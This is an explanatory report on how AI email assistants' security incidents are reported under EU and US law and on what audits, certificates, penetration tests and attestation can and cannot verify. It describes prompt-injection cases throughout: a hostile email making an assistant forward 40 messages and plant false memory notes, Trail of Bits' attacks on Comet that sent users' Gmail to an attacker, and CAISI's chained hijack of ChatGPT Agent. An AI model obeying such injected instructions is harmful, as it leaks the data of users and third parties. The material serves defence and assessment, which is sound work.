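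Article 33 of the GDPR, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, requires the controller to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, "where feasible". If the controller takes longer, it must explain the delay. It does not have to notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, but it must still keep a record of the breach that the authority can check.

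*Notification of data breaches*, from the Greek data protection authority (HDPA), lists what the notice should contain, including the nature, scope, cause and consequences of the breach, the categories of people affected, and the measures taken. The controller can send this information in stages if it doesn't yet know everything.

Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected, in clear and plain language, when the risk to them is likely to be high. DATUREX reproduces the exceptions, one of which covers data the thief cannot read, such as encrypted data. This does not help an operator whose assistant forwarded readable emails. Another exception applies if later measures make the high risk unlikely, but revoking a token does not retrieve messages already sent. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, the controller can make a public announcement instead. The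 authority can also order a controller to tell people.

The EU may soon loosen these rules. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, representing member states' governments, agreed a negotiating position on changes to the GDPR. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the proposed changes would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require notice to the authority only when a high risk is likely. Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), so the 72-hour rule still applies.

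### Where users may lawfully hear nothing

None of these rules requires the operator to tell users about a flaw if nobody has exploited it or reached personal data through it. The ReLeak flaws in Copilot seem to fit this description, since the researchers knew of no affected customers. Users learned about them because the researchers chose to publish.

A user may also hear nothing after a real breach. Under the GDPR, a controller that judges there is some risk, but not a high one, only has to tell the authority. In a workplace, the operator can meet its duty by telling the employer, which then decides whether it must tell staff or anyone else. Users are more likely to hear if the Cyber Resilience Act applies, because it requires manufacturers to inform affected users about actively exploited vulnerabilities even if no personal data leaked.

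The controller is the first to assess the risk, and it has a commercial reason to rate it low. The authority can overrule that assessment, but may never look at a breach that the controller decided not to report. If the bank balances that Muse gave a Meta employee were fictitious, there was probably no breach to assess, and only Meta has the records that could show this.

### The AI Act and the United States

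Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, it has applied since 2 August 2026, but later amendments deferred the requirements for high-risk systems themselves. Those now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Article 73 may therefore have little practical effect until those dates, and an ordinary email assistant may never count as high-risk.

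The duty also applies only if an incident causes one of the harms the Act lists. An attacker could control a high-risk assistant for a month without triggering the duty if the attack caused none of those harms. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that flaws like EchoLeak fall outside Article 73 for this reason.

Every US state has its own breach law, and there is no single national equivalent of the GDPR's notice rule. The state laws typically apply when someone obtains a person's name together with a listed item, such as a Social Security number or bank account details. A thief could take years of private letters without triggering most of these laws. Some states set a deadline in days, while others require notice without unreasonable delay.

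The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices, such as false claims about security. This general power does not create a duty to report every breach, but a separate FTC rule requires some health apps to give notice of breaches.

### What a useful report contains

A GDPR notice must describe the breach and its consequences, but it may not include enough detail for another operator to recognise the same attack. Pustozerova and colleagues found no security reporting standard for AI agents, so in September 2026 they proposed a preliminary one that drew on 23 experts from universities and industry.

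Suppose a malicious email makes an assistant forward 40 messages, which contain other people's data, to an outside address. A report that follows the proposal might include these details:

| Element | What the report might record |
| --- | --- |
| Sequence of actions | The user asks for a summary; the assistant reads 12 new emails, searches for "invoice" and forwards 40 messages |
| Data and memory | The fourth email held the hostile text; the assistant also saved a note calling the outside address "the user's backup account" |
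| Tools and versions | Mail connector 5.1 could read, send and delete; the assistant used it only to read and send |
| Permissions and autonomy | The settings allowed sending without approval, and nobody approved these messages |
| Delegation | The user started the task; the assistant passed the search to a second assistant, which used the user's own permissions |

The report needs to cover the full sequence of events because every component may have worked as its developer intended, leaving no faulty component to identify.

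Responders can see from the memory record that they need to remove the false note about the backup account. Tool versions let other operators check whether they use the same connector.

The proposal separates what the assistant could do from what it did, for both tools and autonomy. In this case, the connector could have deleted mail but didn't, so the attack could have been worse. If an assistant sent an outside message without the approval its settings required, that would suggest a broken control rather than a permissive design.

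The delegation record shows whose authority the assistant used. If the second assistant had its own account with access to every employee's mail, the operator would need to fix that access as well. The record also helps distinguish a hijacking from a dangerous request the user really made, which may not be a security incident.

Pustozerova and colleagues do not specify which fields should be mandatory in an incident report. This is a big gap, because an operator with 72 hours to report can't document every message between every component, and may answer carelessly if the form requires everything.

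### Why six months of logs can be too short

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but the logging rules are among the deferred requirements. They don't specify log fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that six months may pass before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker planted in stages.

For example, an email on 12 January gets the assistant to save a note that the user's accountant is moving office. Another on 5 March adds a false email address for the accountant. On 20 September, the user asks the assistant to send the accountant tax papers, and the theft is discovered the same day. Logs are kept for six months, so the investigator can go back only to 20 March. Both notes are still in the assistant's memory, but the investigator can't tell from the logs which emails they came from or whether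 the same sender planted anything else.

Organisations could address this problem in an assistant's memory by keeping a short record of each note's source for as long as the note exists. This would be better than keeping every log for years, because the GDPR requires organisations to limit the personal data they keep. An assistant that saves four notes a day would produce about 1,500 of these records a year, and they need not contain the text of any email.

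### The risks of a full report

The proposed fields include complete message histories, all the data the assistant read and the authentication tokens it used. If the operator put all of this into its report on the forwarded emails, it would send the 40 private messages to more people. Including a working token would be worse, so the operator should revoke the token first and give only an identifier for it.

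A detailed report can also help attackers target assistants that still have the flaw. Pustozerova and colleagues add that someone who knows what reports record could design an attack that leaves no trace in them, or attack a company to force it to disclose confidential information in a report. If the recipient uses an AI assistant to sort reports, a malicious email quoted in a report might hijack that assistant too.

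One proposal is to separate the evidence an operator keeps from the information it discloses. The public, people trying to reproduce the attack, and courts would each get a different level of detail. Public reports could use broad categories, such as "malicious email, mail tool, 11 to 100 messages", instead of a narrative. Categories that are too broad would hide differences between attacks, while very narrow ones could identify the victim.

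Fear of exposure can also stop organisations from reporting. EU aviation rules address this by combining mandatory and voluntary reporting, removing identifying details, and not punishing those who report. AI security could use a similar system. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked better sharing of information and incidents as the second most important AI security priority.

### Applying the rules to the 40 messages

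Suppose the operator offers this assistant to private customers in the EU through a phone app. An alert arrives on Monday morning, and by 15:00 the operator is reasonably certain that a malicious email caused the forwarding. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the operator must send an early warning by 15:00 on Tuesday and a fuller notice by 15:00 on Thursday. If it adds a recipient check on Friday, it has 14 days from then to file the final report. It must also inform the affected customer.

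Under the GDPR, what the operator must do depends on what the messages say:

| Contents of the 40 messages | Likely risk to people | Tell the authority by Thursday? | Tell the people affected? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shop newsletters | Little or none | No | No |
| Friends' addresses and holiday dates | Some | Yes | Not required |
| Medical letters and bank statements | High | Yes | Yes |

These judgements are plausible, but an authority might disagree, for instance because burglars could use holiday dates to learn when a house will be empty. Under the Council's proposal, the operator would no longer have to notify the authority in the middle case.

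If the messages contain medical letters, the people affected include everyone whose data is in them, not only the customer. If 25 people wrote the messages, the operator can find their addresses in the emails and could hardly claim that contacting them takes disproportionate effort. Someone who appears only in the text, such as a colleague whose illness a friend mentions, is harder to reach. The operator may have to ask its customer for help, or rely on a public announcement that the colleague may never see.

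If an employer had provided the assistant, the operator would have to tell the employer without undue delay, and the employer would notify the authority and the people affected. If the assistant ran only in a browser, the Cyber Resilience Act would probably not apply. The newsletter case would then require no outside report, even though an attacker could use the same method to steal another customer's medical letters.

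## What kinds of independent review exist, and what does each examine?

Incident reports come from the operator after something has gone wrong. Earlier evidence has to come from outside reviewers, who may examine the operator's paperwork, its servers or the assistant itself. An audit can last months without testing how the assistant responds to a hostile email, so a buyer needs to know what kind of review an operator is advertising.

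### SOC 2 reports

A SOC 2 report is an assurance report, an outside auditor's written opinion on whether stated controls existed and operated. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the rules for these reports. The operator describes its system and lists its controls, such as removing a departing employee's access within a day. The auditor then interviews staff, reads policies and inspects records.

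A Type I report gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months, so it is much stronger evidence. But auditors usually check samples. Suppose 120 people leave the company during the period and six keep their access for too long. An auditor who picks 25 of the 120 at random has about a 24% chance of missing all six.

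For an AI assistant, a SOC 2 Type II report is useful evidence about matters such as who can open the store of refresh tokens, but poor evidence about prompt injection. Lenny Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* explains that SOC 2 covers a vendor's general controls but not the risks specific to AI agents. An operator could list a monthly injection test among its controls, but the auditor would mainly check that staff ran the test and followed up on the results, not whether a skilled attacker would get through.

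### ISO certificates

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An accredited certification body checks how the company identifies risks, assigns responsibility for them, chooses controls and corrects failures. According to arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)*, the standard does not specify technical requirements for an application. Two companies could therefore both be certified even if only one has a mail tool that checks recipients. The Frontier Model Forum still considers the standard relevant to the infrastructure beneath an assistant.

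ISO/IEC 42001 applies a similar approach to AI. It covers how an organisation manages AI from development to retirement, but Sensiba, an audit firm, notes that it "does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards actually work". Sensiba sells audits against a competing standard, so it has a reason to stress this gap. Zeltser, who doesn't audit against either standard, makes the same distinction.

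ISO management-system certificates normally last three years. Under its terms for several other ISO standards, TÜV NORD, a German certification body, audits clients again at least once per calendar year and requires them to report major changes to their management systems. Replacing an assistant's model could change how the assistant responds to hostile emails without changing the management system.

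### Google's assessment of apps that read Gmail

Google requires a more technical review of any application that uses restricted scopes, which include permission to read Gmail. According to Google's *Security Assessment*, the review is meant to verify that the application can handle data securely and delete users' data on request. If the application passes, the assessor issues a "Letter of Validation".

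The assessment follows the Cloud App Security Assessment (CASA), a scheme run by the App Defense Alliance, an industry group that Google, Meta and Microsoft support. CASA's requirements come from an application security standard published by OWASP, a software security non-profit. Leviathan Security's *Cloud Application Security Assessment (CASA)* lists 14 categories of tests, including authentication and access control.

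App Defense Alliance's *Assurance Levels* describes two levels, AL1 and AL2, which have the same requirements but use different methods of assessment. At AL2, an authorised laboratory tests the application, the infrastructure it runs on and every place that stores user data. Google chooses the level based on factors such as the number of users and the scopes the application requests. An application that has passed at AL2 stays at that level in later years.

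A developer has to pass every requirement that applies to its application, but the App Defense Alliance accepts some existing certificates as evidence for particular requirements, so the laboratory may not test everything from scratch. Several badges on an operator's website may therefore partly reflect the same audit work.

Google's *Annual Recertification* requires a comprehensive new test every 12 months, even if the developer has changed nothing. TAC Security's *Statement of Validation* (2025) is a published example of a pass letter. It was issued to a company called Intuist on 10 December 2025, is valid for a year, and confirms that Intuist "has satisfied CASA application security requirements".

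Permission to send mail but not read it does not trigger this assessment. Nango, which makes software for connecting applications, lists sending among the "sensitive" scopes, for which Google does its own verification but does not require a laboratory test. That makes sense if the aim is to protect stored mail, but less sense for an assistant, because a hijacked assistant could use the permission to write to the user's bank in the user's name.

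A good laboratory could find flaws like the authentication error that exposed the Muse test machines, but Google's description of the assessment does not mention prompt injection. The Linux Foundation's *App Defense Alliance Launches Certified Products Portal* (2026) reported in May that the Alliance's assessment for AI was still under development. The review required before a third-party assistant can access a Gmail inbox therefore seems to omit the attack that such an assistant is most exposed to.

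### Penetration tests and the Comet review

In a penetration test, an operator pays specialists to attack its running system for a fixed time, usually days or weeks. In a code review, they read the source code instead, and many engagements combine the two. Their access ranges from an ordinary test account to all the code and server settings. The result is a list of the flaws those specialists found in the version they examined, and it covers prompt injection only if the operator included that in the scope.

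These reports are often private, but business customers can ask for them. OpenAI suggests asking a vendor for its threat model and past security audits before connecting its service to an assistant. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tells auditors to verify the results of independent assessments, including the security tests behind them.

Trail of Bits audited Perplexity's Comet browser in April 2025, and Perplexity allowed it to publish an account of the work. That makes the audit one of the more informative private reviews of a consumer assistant. Comet's assistant can read the page the user is viewing, search the browsing history and operate the browser much as a person would, including on sites where the user is logged in.

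Trail of Bits divided the system into two trust zones: the user's computer, which held cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which held chats and the assistant's sessions. The reviewers then looked for tools that moved data between the zones, because an attacker who controlled the model could use those tools too.

The reviewers built five working attacks from their four injection techniques. Each attack began when the user asked for a summary of a page the attacker controlled, and ended with the user's Gmail messages on the attacker's server. Comet failed to separate the page's text from the user's instructions. Some attacks displayed a fake security check, and others used text that imitated messages from the user or the system. The attacker didn't need to steal a password or access token because the browser was already logged in to Gmail.

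One of the attacks contained three accidental spelling mistakes. When the reviewers corrected them, the assistant recognised the message as fraudulent and ignored it. Someone testing a fix who corrected the spelling first could therefore have wrongly concluded that the assistant was safe.

Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the review had helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". The published account shows that the attacks worked in April 2025, but it includes no success rates or retest results, so readers have only Perplexity's word that the gaps were closed.

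### How government teams tested ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 a team from CAISI, the US government's AI standards centre, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI assistant that can browse the web and act on sites where the user is logged in. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the fullest account. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the product after its release. The team included specialists in conventional security and in hijacking AI assistants.

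The team found two conventional security flaws. Other protections in the product seemed to stop attackers from using them, but the team found it could get past those protections by also hijacking the model. Under certain circumstances, the combined attack would have let a sophisticated attacker remotely control the computer the assistant was using for that session, and from there impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

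The whole chain worked about half the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried three times would have had about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day. OpenAI does not specify which part it fixed, but it was probably the conventional flaws, which are easier to repair.

This case is the best argument for having one team test both kinds of weakness. A conventional tester might have recorded the two flaws as harmless. A red team that only wrote hostile web pages might have misled the model without discovering that this could give an outsider control of the computer. CAISI's team also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

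The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) worked with OpenAI over the same months on a different problem. Starting in May, it tested whether users could get past the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The tests treated the user as the attacker, so they provide little evidence about whether a stranger's email could take over someone's account.

OpenAI gave UK AISI far more access than a penetration tester normally gets. It provided unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off selected protections so that the testers could examine the others separately, and did not ban the testers' accounts for suspicious behaviour. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and some of them led OpenAI to correct settings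 that had let harmful content through without triggering moderation.

With similar access to an email assistant, government testers could check its other controls while the injection classifier is switched off.

The 50% success rate and the one-day repair time are OpenAI's figures. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms the work took place and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the agency had access to non-public tools and details of the safeguards, but it gives no numbers either. Both agencies endorsed the publication, which makes a serious error in OpenAI's account less likely.

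The two agencies also worked with Gray Swan, a firm that organises red-teaming competitions, to analyse more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 people to hijack 13 models from different companies. NIST reports that at least one attack succeeded against each model. The competition tested the models in simulated tasks, not in finished products with their own controls.

All of this testing depends on agreements with the developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024, and more companies joined in May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. An agreement by itself doesn't show that CAISI has attacked a particular company's email assistant.

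### AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. Zeltser reports that the standard has more than 50 controls in six areas, including security and privacy, and that AIUC promotes it as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". Unlike SOC 2, AIUC-1 requires tests for prompt injection.

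According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the assessment has three steps. AIUC first helps the company close gaps in its policies and software. It then attacks the assistant in production to look for problems such as injection, data leaks and unsafe tool calls. Finally, an accredited auditor evaluates the evidence against the standard. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation for this work, says auditors must review production code, settings and logs, and that the assistant must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. Its service description says the finished report goes to AIUC, which issues the certificate.

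The full audit happens once a year, with new technical tests every quarter. This schedule suits a product whose model may change several times between audits. A buyer should ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

A pass is also hard to interpret without the underlying test results. Even if the assistant resisted every prompt, an attacker who adapts could do much better, as Nasr and colleagues found.

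AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Other schemes divide these roles between organisations. Zack Korman, who found the gap in Copilot's audit log, argues that combining them creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to test properly, because they would lose money if a certified assistant caused an insured loss.

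That reply is somewhat persuasive, but it depends on how much insurance AIUC sells compared with certificates, and on whether the policies cover the harm in question, since a stolen medical letter may cost an insurer nothing.

AIUC-1 also does not define "AI agent", so the company decides which assistant, tools and data flows the certificate covers. A certificate for a customer-service chatbot would be no evidence about the same company's email assistant. Even so, AIUC-1 is the only recurring certificate described here that requires prompt injection testing, and a buyer who can see the test results should give them more weight than another management certificate.

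### Proving which software a server runs

Reviewers normally inspect one copy of the software, which may differ from the version the operator is running when people use it. Remote attestation lets outsiders check, using cryptographic evidence, which software a server is running. Apple uses it for Private Cloud Compute, the system it announced in June 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac to handle alone.

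Suppose a user asks an iPhone to summarise a long email, and the phone needs a server's help:

1. Reviewers inspect the software. Apple publishes the software images for its production servers, along with tools for examining them, so researchers who don't work for Apple can look for code that stores or leaks data.
2. Apple records each build in a public log. The entry contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the software, a short value that changes if anyone alters even one character. Apple can add entries to the log but can't remove or replace one without others being able to notice.
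3. The server proves which build it started. A security chip takes the fingerprint at startup and signs it with a key that never leaves the hardware. The signed statement also contains an encryption key that belongs to that server.
4. The iPhone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in the log. If both are in order, the phone encrypts the email so that only that server can read it. Otherwise, it refuses to send anything.

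Suppose an Apple employee installs a modified build that secretly keeps a copy of every email. Its fingerprint is not in the log, so iPhones will not use that server. If the employee added the build to the log, iPhones would accept it, but the evidence would be public for researchers to find. The system can't prevent Apple from running bad software, but it makes doing so in secret much harder.

A build can be in the log without anyone having inspected it. Apple promised to publish each image within 90 days of logging it, so a phone may rely on software that no outsider has yet seen. Even after publication, few people have the skills or time to examine every release.

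In 2025, Meta announced a similar design, called Private Processing, for AI features in WhatsApp such as message summaries. Meta hired the security firms NCC Group and Trail of Bits to review it. Reviewers of such a system have to check whether the fingerprint covers everything that affects how the server behaves. If the server loads a settings file after the chip has taken the fingerprint, someone could change that file without the phone detecting it.

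A correct fingerprint doesn't show that the software is free of flaws. If an attacker took over a running server through its kernel, as NebuSec did with a Muse virtual machine, the fingerprint taken at startup could still be correct.

Attestation also doesn't test the model's behaviour. The fingerprint can include the model, which would prove that the operator had not secretly swapped it for another, but it doesn't show which emails can hijack the model. An attested assistant could follow a planted instruction and forward a user's bank statements while running exactly the software the reviewers had approved.

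An email assistant is also a harder case than Private Cloud Compute, which Apple designed to delete a user's data after answering the request. An assistant needs to keep memories and refresh tokens, and it has to send data to other services to be useful. Attestation can give users good evidence that the operator's staff aren't reading their mail on the server, but it doesn't cover data after the assistant sends it elsewhere.

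### The reviews compared

The last column gives the most that a user could fairly conclude from a good result.

| Review | Who examines what | Period | Prompt injection tested? | Conclusion it supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SOC 2 Type I | An accounting firm examines the design of listed controls | One date | No | "These controls were in place on that date" |
| SOC 2 Type II | An accounting firm examines samples of records | Often 6 to 12 months | No | "These controls generally worked during that period" |
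| ISO/IEC 27001 | A certification body examines security management | 3 years, with yearly audits | No | "The company manages security risks in an organised way" |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body examines AI management | 3 years, with yearly audits | No | "The company manages its AI in an organised way" |
| Google's assessment | An authorised laboratory examines the application and, at AL2, its infrastructure and storage | Yearly | Apparently not | "The application met conventional security requirements when tested" |
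| Penetration test or code review | A hired firm attacks the product or reads its code | Days or weeks | Only if the operator asks | "These people found these flaws in this version" |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC attacks the assistant; an auditor examines code, settings and logs | Yearly audit, quarterly tests | Yes | "This assistant met the standard, including its injection tests" |
| CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent | Government specialists attack the released product after early access | July 2025 | Yes, combined with conventional flaws | "This attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI says it fixed it" |
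| Remote attestation | The user's device checks the server's signed fingerprint | Each connection | No | "This server started a publicly recorded build" |

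## What can an independent review not verify?

An independent review can show that an assistant resisted particular attacks at a particular time, but not that it will resist every attack. Even if every attack in a test fails, the true success rate may still be high enough to matter, because attackers can send many emails for almost nothing.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose a reviewer sends an assistant 300 hostile emails and none of them works. Let *p* be the true chance that one such email succeeds. Each email fails with probability 1 − *p*, so if the attempts are independent, all 300 fail with probability (1 − *p*)^300. To find the highest success rate that is still plausible, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* that gives this clean result only a 5% chance:

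(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives 300 × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so 300*p* is about 3 and *p* is about 1%. For *n* failed attempts, the same steps give a limit of 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is the limit used earlier to judge patches.

The reviewer can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%, but can't rule out a rate just under that. At that rate, an attacker who sent 100,000 similar emails could expect about 1,000 successes.

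| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Expected successes in 100,000 emails at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

A clean result can also be luck. If attacks had a true success rate of 1% against each of 20 assistants, about one of the assistants would pass a 300-email test without a failure. A company could repeat the test until it got a clean result and publish only that one, so readers need to know how many tests it ran.

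Even the 1% limit holds only for attacks like those in the test. The calculation treats the 300 emails as a random sample of what the assistant will face, but real attackers revise their emails until one works, as Nasr and colleagues did. Repeated emails also weaken the result. If the reviewer wrote ten emails and sent each one 30 times, the 300 failures are good evidence about those ten, but ten failed wordings are still compatible with about 26% of similar emails working.

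The best remedy is to let skilled testers adapt their attacks and to report how many distinct attacks they tried. Reviewers should also test the controls outside the model separately, because testing whether a recipient check blocks a forbidden address gives a yes-or-no result.

### The assistant changes after the review

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. One cause is what they call configuration drift. Even if the model stays the same, the operator may add a tool, relax a filter or change the instructions, and any of these changes can make an attack easier.

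The flaw that earned the largest award in Muse's bug bounty appeared only when Meta moved the service to a new arrangement of servers. A reviewer who tested the service a week earlier could have written a correct report that the move soon made out of date.

Conventional audits have the same problem. KPMG's *Beyond compliance* (2025) says an auditor with a "checklist mentality" may not notice changes such as the introduction of AI. KPMG sells audits and benefits from criticising cheaper ones, but the risk is real. A company might pass its SOC 2 audit in January, connect an assistant to its email in March, and still be showing customers the January report in the autumn.

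More frequent tests help, but if an operator replaces the model every six weeks, quarterly tests would cover fewer than half the versions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions their findings depend on, and want the findings to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. For an email assistant, the conditions might include the model version, the list of connectors and whether it can send without approval. Users could then see that a review had lapsed, which an ordinary certificate doesn't show before its expiry date.

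### Components outside the scope

An operator may pass a review of its own servers and still expose users' data through a supplier. Data held by Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, was exposed this way in November 2026. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers obtained chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion workspaces by breaching Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. Most of the transcripts were unattributable, which presumably makes it harder to warn the people affected. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that this was Fireworks' second hack in weeks.

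A review limited to Notion's own systems could not have found a flaw in Fireworks' systems. A SOC 2 report can exclude, or "carve out", a supplier's controls, so Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises readers to check whether the report covers the services they depend on. For an assistant, these include the services that run the model, provide its connectors and store its logs.

A list of official suppliers may still be incomplete. In April 2026, an intruder reached Vercel's systems using a token from Context.ai. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but one employee had connected the service to a work account. Trend Micro uses the case to show how such connections let attackers bypass defences at the edge of a company's network. To find these connections, a reviewer would need to inspect the permissions that employees had granted in Google Workspace.

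Sometimes, too, no single company can review the whole product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own assistants. HubSpot can't foresee every way its customers will use Breeze, and the customers can't inspect the underlying model. A test of Breeze's default settings is weak evidence about an assistant that a customer has connected to its payment system, so the customer has to test the finished assistant.

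### Evidence the company supplies

Reviewers who see only what the company chooses to show them can miss the most important evidence. In the earlier example, an auditor checks whether 120 departing employees lost their access on time, and six did not. If the company leaves those six off the list, the auditor can check all 114 remaining names and find nothing wrong. Better sampling from that list doesn't help, so the auditor needs to get the list directly from the payroll system.

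The same problem affects tests of the assistant. A company might give reviewers a copy with a stricter injection filter than customers get, perhaps only because the test version is newer. Reviewers can check for this by repeating some attacks through ordinary accounts opened without telling the company. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using statistical "signatures" to compare the behaviour of the audited model with that of the public one. Remote attestation could provide stronger evidence that the software is the same.

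Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators in 2025 had only the same access as ordinary users. Reviewers with this access test the product people actually use rather than a special test copy, but they cannot inspect the token store or switch off a classifier to see what happens when it misses an attack. A good review needs both ordinary user access and access to the system's internals.

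Even reviewers with extensive access may not detect deliberate deception by a company. Brundage and colleagues say that audits lasting weeks or months can find honest errors but are less likely to detect fraud.

### Logs with missing entries

A reviewer who finds no sign of an intrusion in the logs cannot rule one out, because the logs may be incomplete, as Copilot's audit log was.

Reviewers can test the logging by having the assistant perform known actions and checking that each one appears in the log. If the assistant opens 50 files and all 50 are logged, the log could still be missing up to about 6% of such events, by the rule of three. The choice of test actions matters as much as the number. The Copilot gap appeared when users asked for an answer without a link to the file, so a test of 50 ordinary requests might have missed it.

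A reviewer can find entries missing from the operator's log by comparing it with the mail provider's log, if the provider still has it. If neither company recorded any events for a period, the reviewer should report that activity in that period is unknown, not that there were no problems.

### Findings that stay confidential

Operators have good reasons to keep some findings private until the flaw is fixed, but the public then can't tell a thorough review from a superficial one.

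Staufer and colleagues looked for public evidence about 30 widely used AI products that can act for their users, including ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot agents and Perplexity's Comet. They used documents published by the end of 2025 and wrote to the developers, but did not test the products themselves. This is what they found:

| Public information | Products out of 30 |
| --- | --- |
| No compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001 | 5 |
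| Bug bounty or a programme for reporting flaws | 18 |
| No results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information about outside testing | 23 |
| Documented outside testing | 3 |

The last two rows add up to 26, and the paper doesn't explain the status of the other four products. The three products with documented outside testing were Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. The contrast between the first row and the others suggests that a buyer will usually find a compliance badge but rarely a test of the product.

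HubSpot's Breeze is one example. Staufer and colleagues found that the company advertised compliance with SOC 2 and other standards and mentioned a penetration test by a firm called PacketLabs, but published neither the test's method nor its results. A reader couldn't tell whether PacketLabs had tried prompt injection or how many serious flaws it had found.

These counts include only testing that was disclosed. Staufer and colleagues found no outside testing of Comet, although Trail of Bits had run test attacks on it in April 2025 and published its account in 2026, after the Index's cut-off date. Some of the other 22 products may also have had private reviews. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

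The AI Agent Index website still presented the 2025 edition in June 2026, so the figures don't cover products launched after that edition, such as Muse, or show whether disclosure has improved since.

A company could publish a short summary without giving attackers a working method. Brundage and colleagues recommend publishing a redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. The public summary should at least state the scope, the dates, the number of serious findings and how many remained unresolved.

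### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

The company under review normally picks and pays the reviewer, so a strict reviewer risks losing the client. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop huge accounting frauds, as warnings about auditors that depend on a few large clients.

Allegations in 2026 about Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits, raised the same concern. DeepDelver's *Delve*, an anonymous post by someone who said they worked for one of its clients, accused the company of selling fake compliance. The post drew on a leaked spreadsheet and leaked audit reports. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the post alleged that some audit conclusions existed before the observation period ended, and that reports marked controls as effective despite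 missing evidence about access reviews, logging or incident response tests.

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies this. The company says it issues no audit reports and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and write the final opinions. Customers can choose their own auditor or one from Delve's network. Delve describes its ready-made board minutes and policies as templates for customers to edit, and says similar wording across reports is normal when companies follow the same standards. The Tech (2026) quotes Delve's chief executive as saying the anonymous posts relied on "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context". The start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its programme, which one of the founders called "parting ways".

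The allegations remain disputed, and some of the evidence has an innocent explanation, since two companies with the same controls would have similar lists of controls in their reports. Identical test results, or results dated before the tests, would be harder to explain. Delve says customers edit a draft report before the auditors test the controls. This makes the auditors' independence especially important, though it doesn't prove that anyone decided the outcome early. The auditors' working papers should contain dated samples of the evidence, so they would resolve more of the dispute than either side's statements.

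A customer reading one finished SOC 2 report could hardly have detected such a fraud. Comparing many reports might help. According to Mondaq, a finding of "zero incidents" across dozens or hundreds of organisations should invite scrutiny.

Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of all financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and AI companies. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. These rules would reduce the pressure on auditors, but companies would still be paying them, so the paper calls for urgent work on other ways to fund audits.

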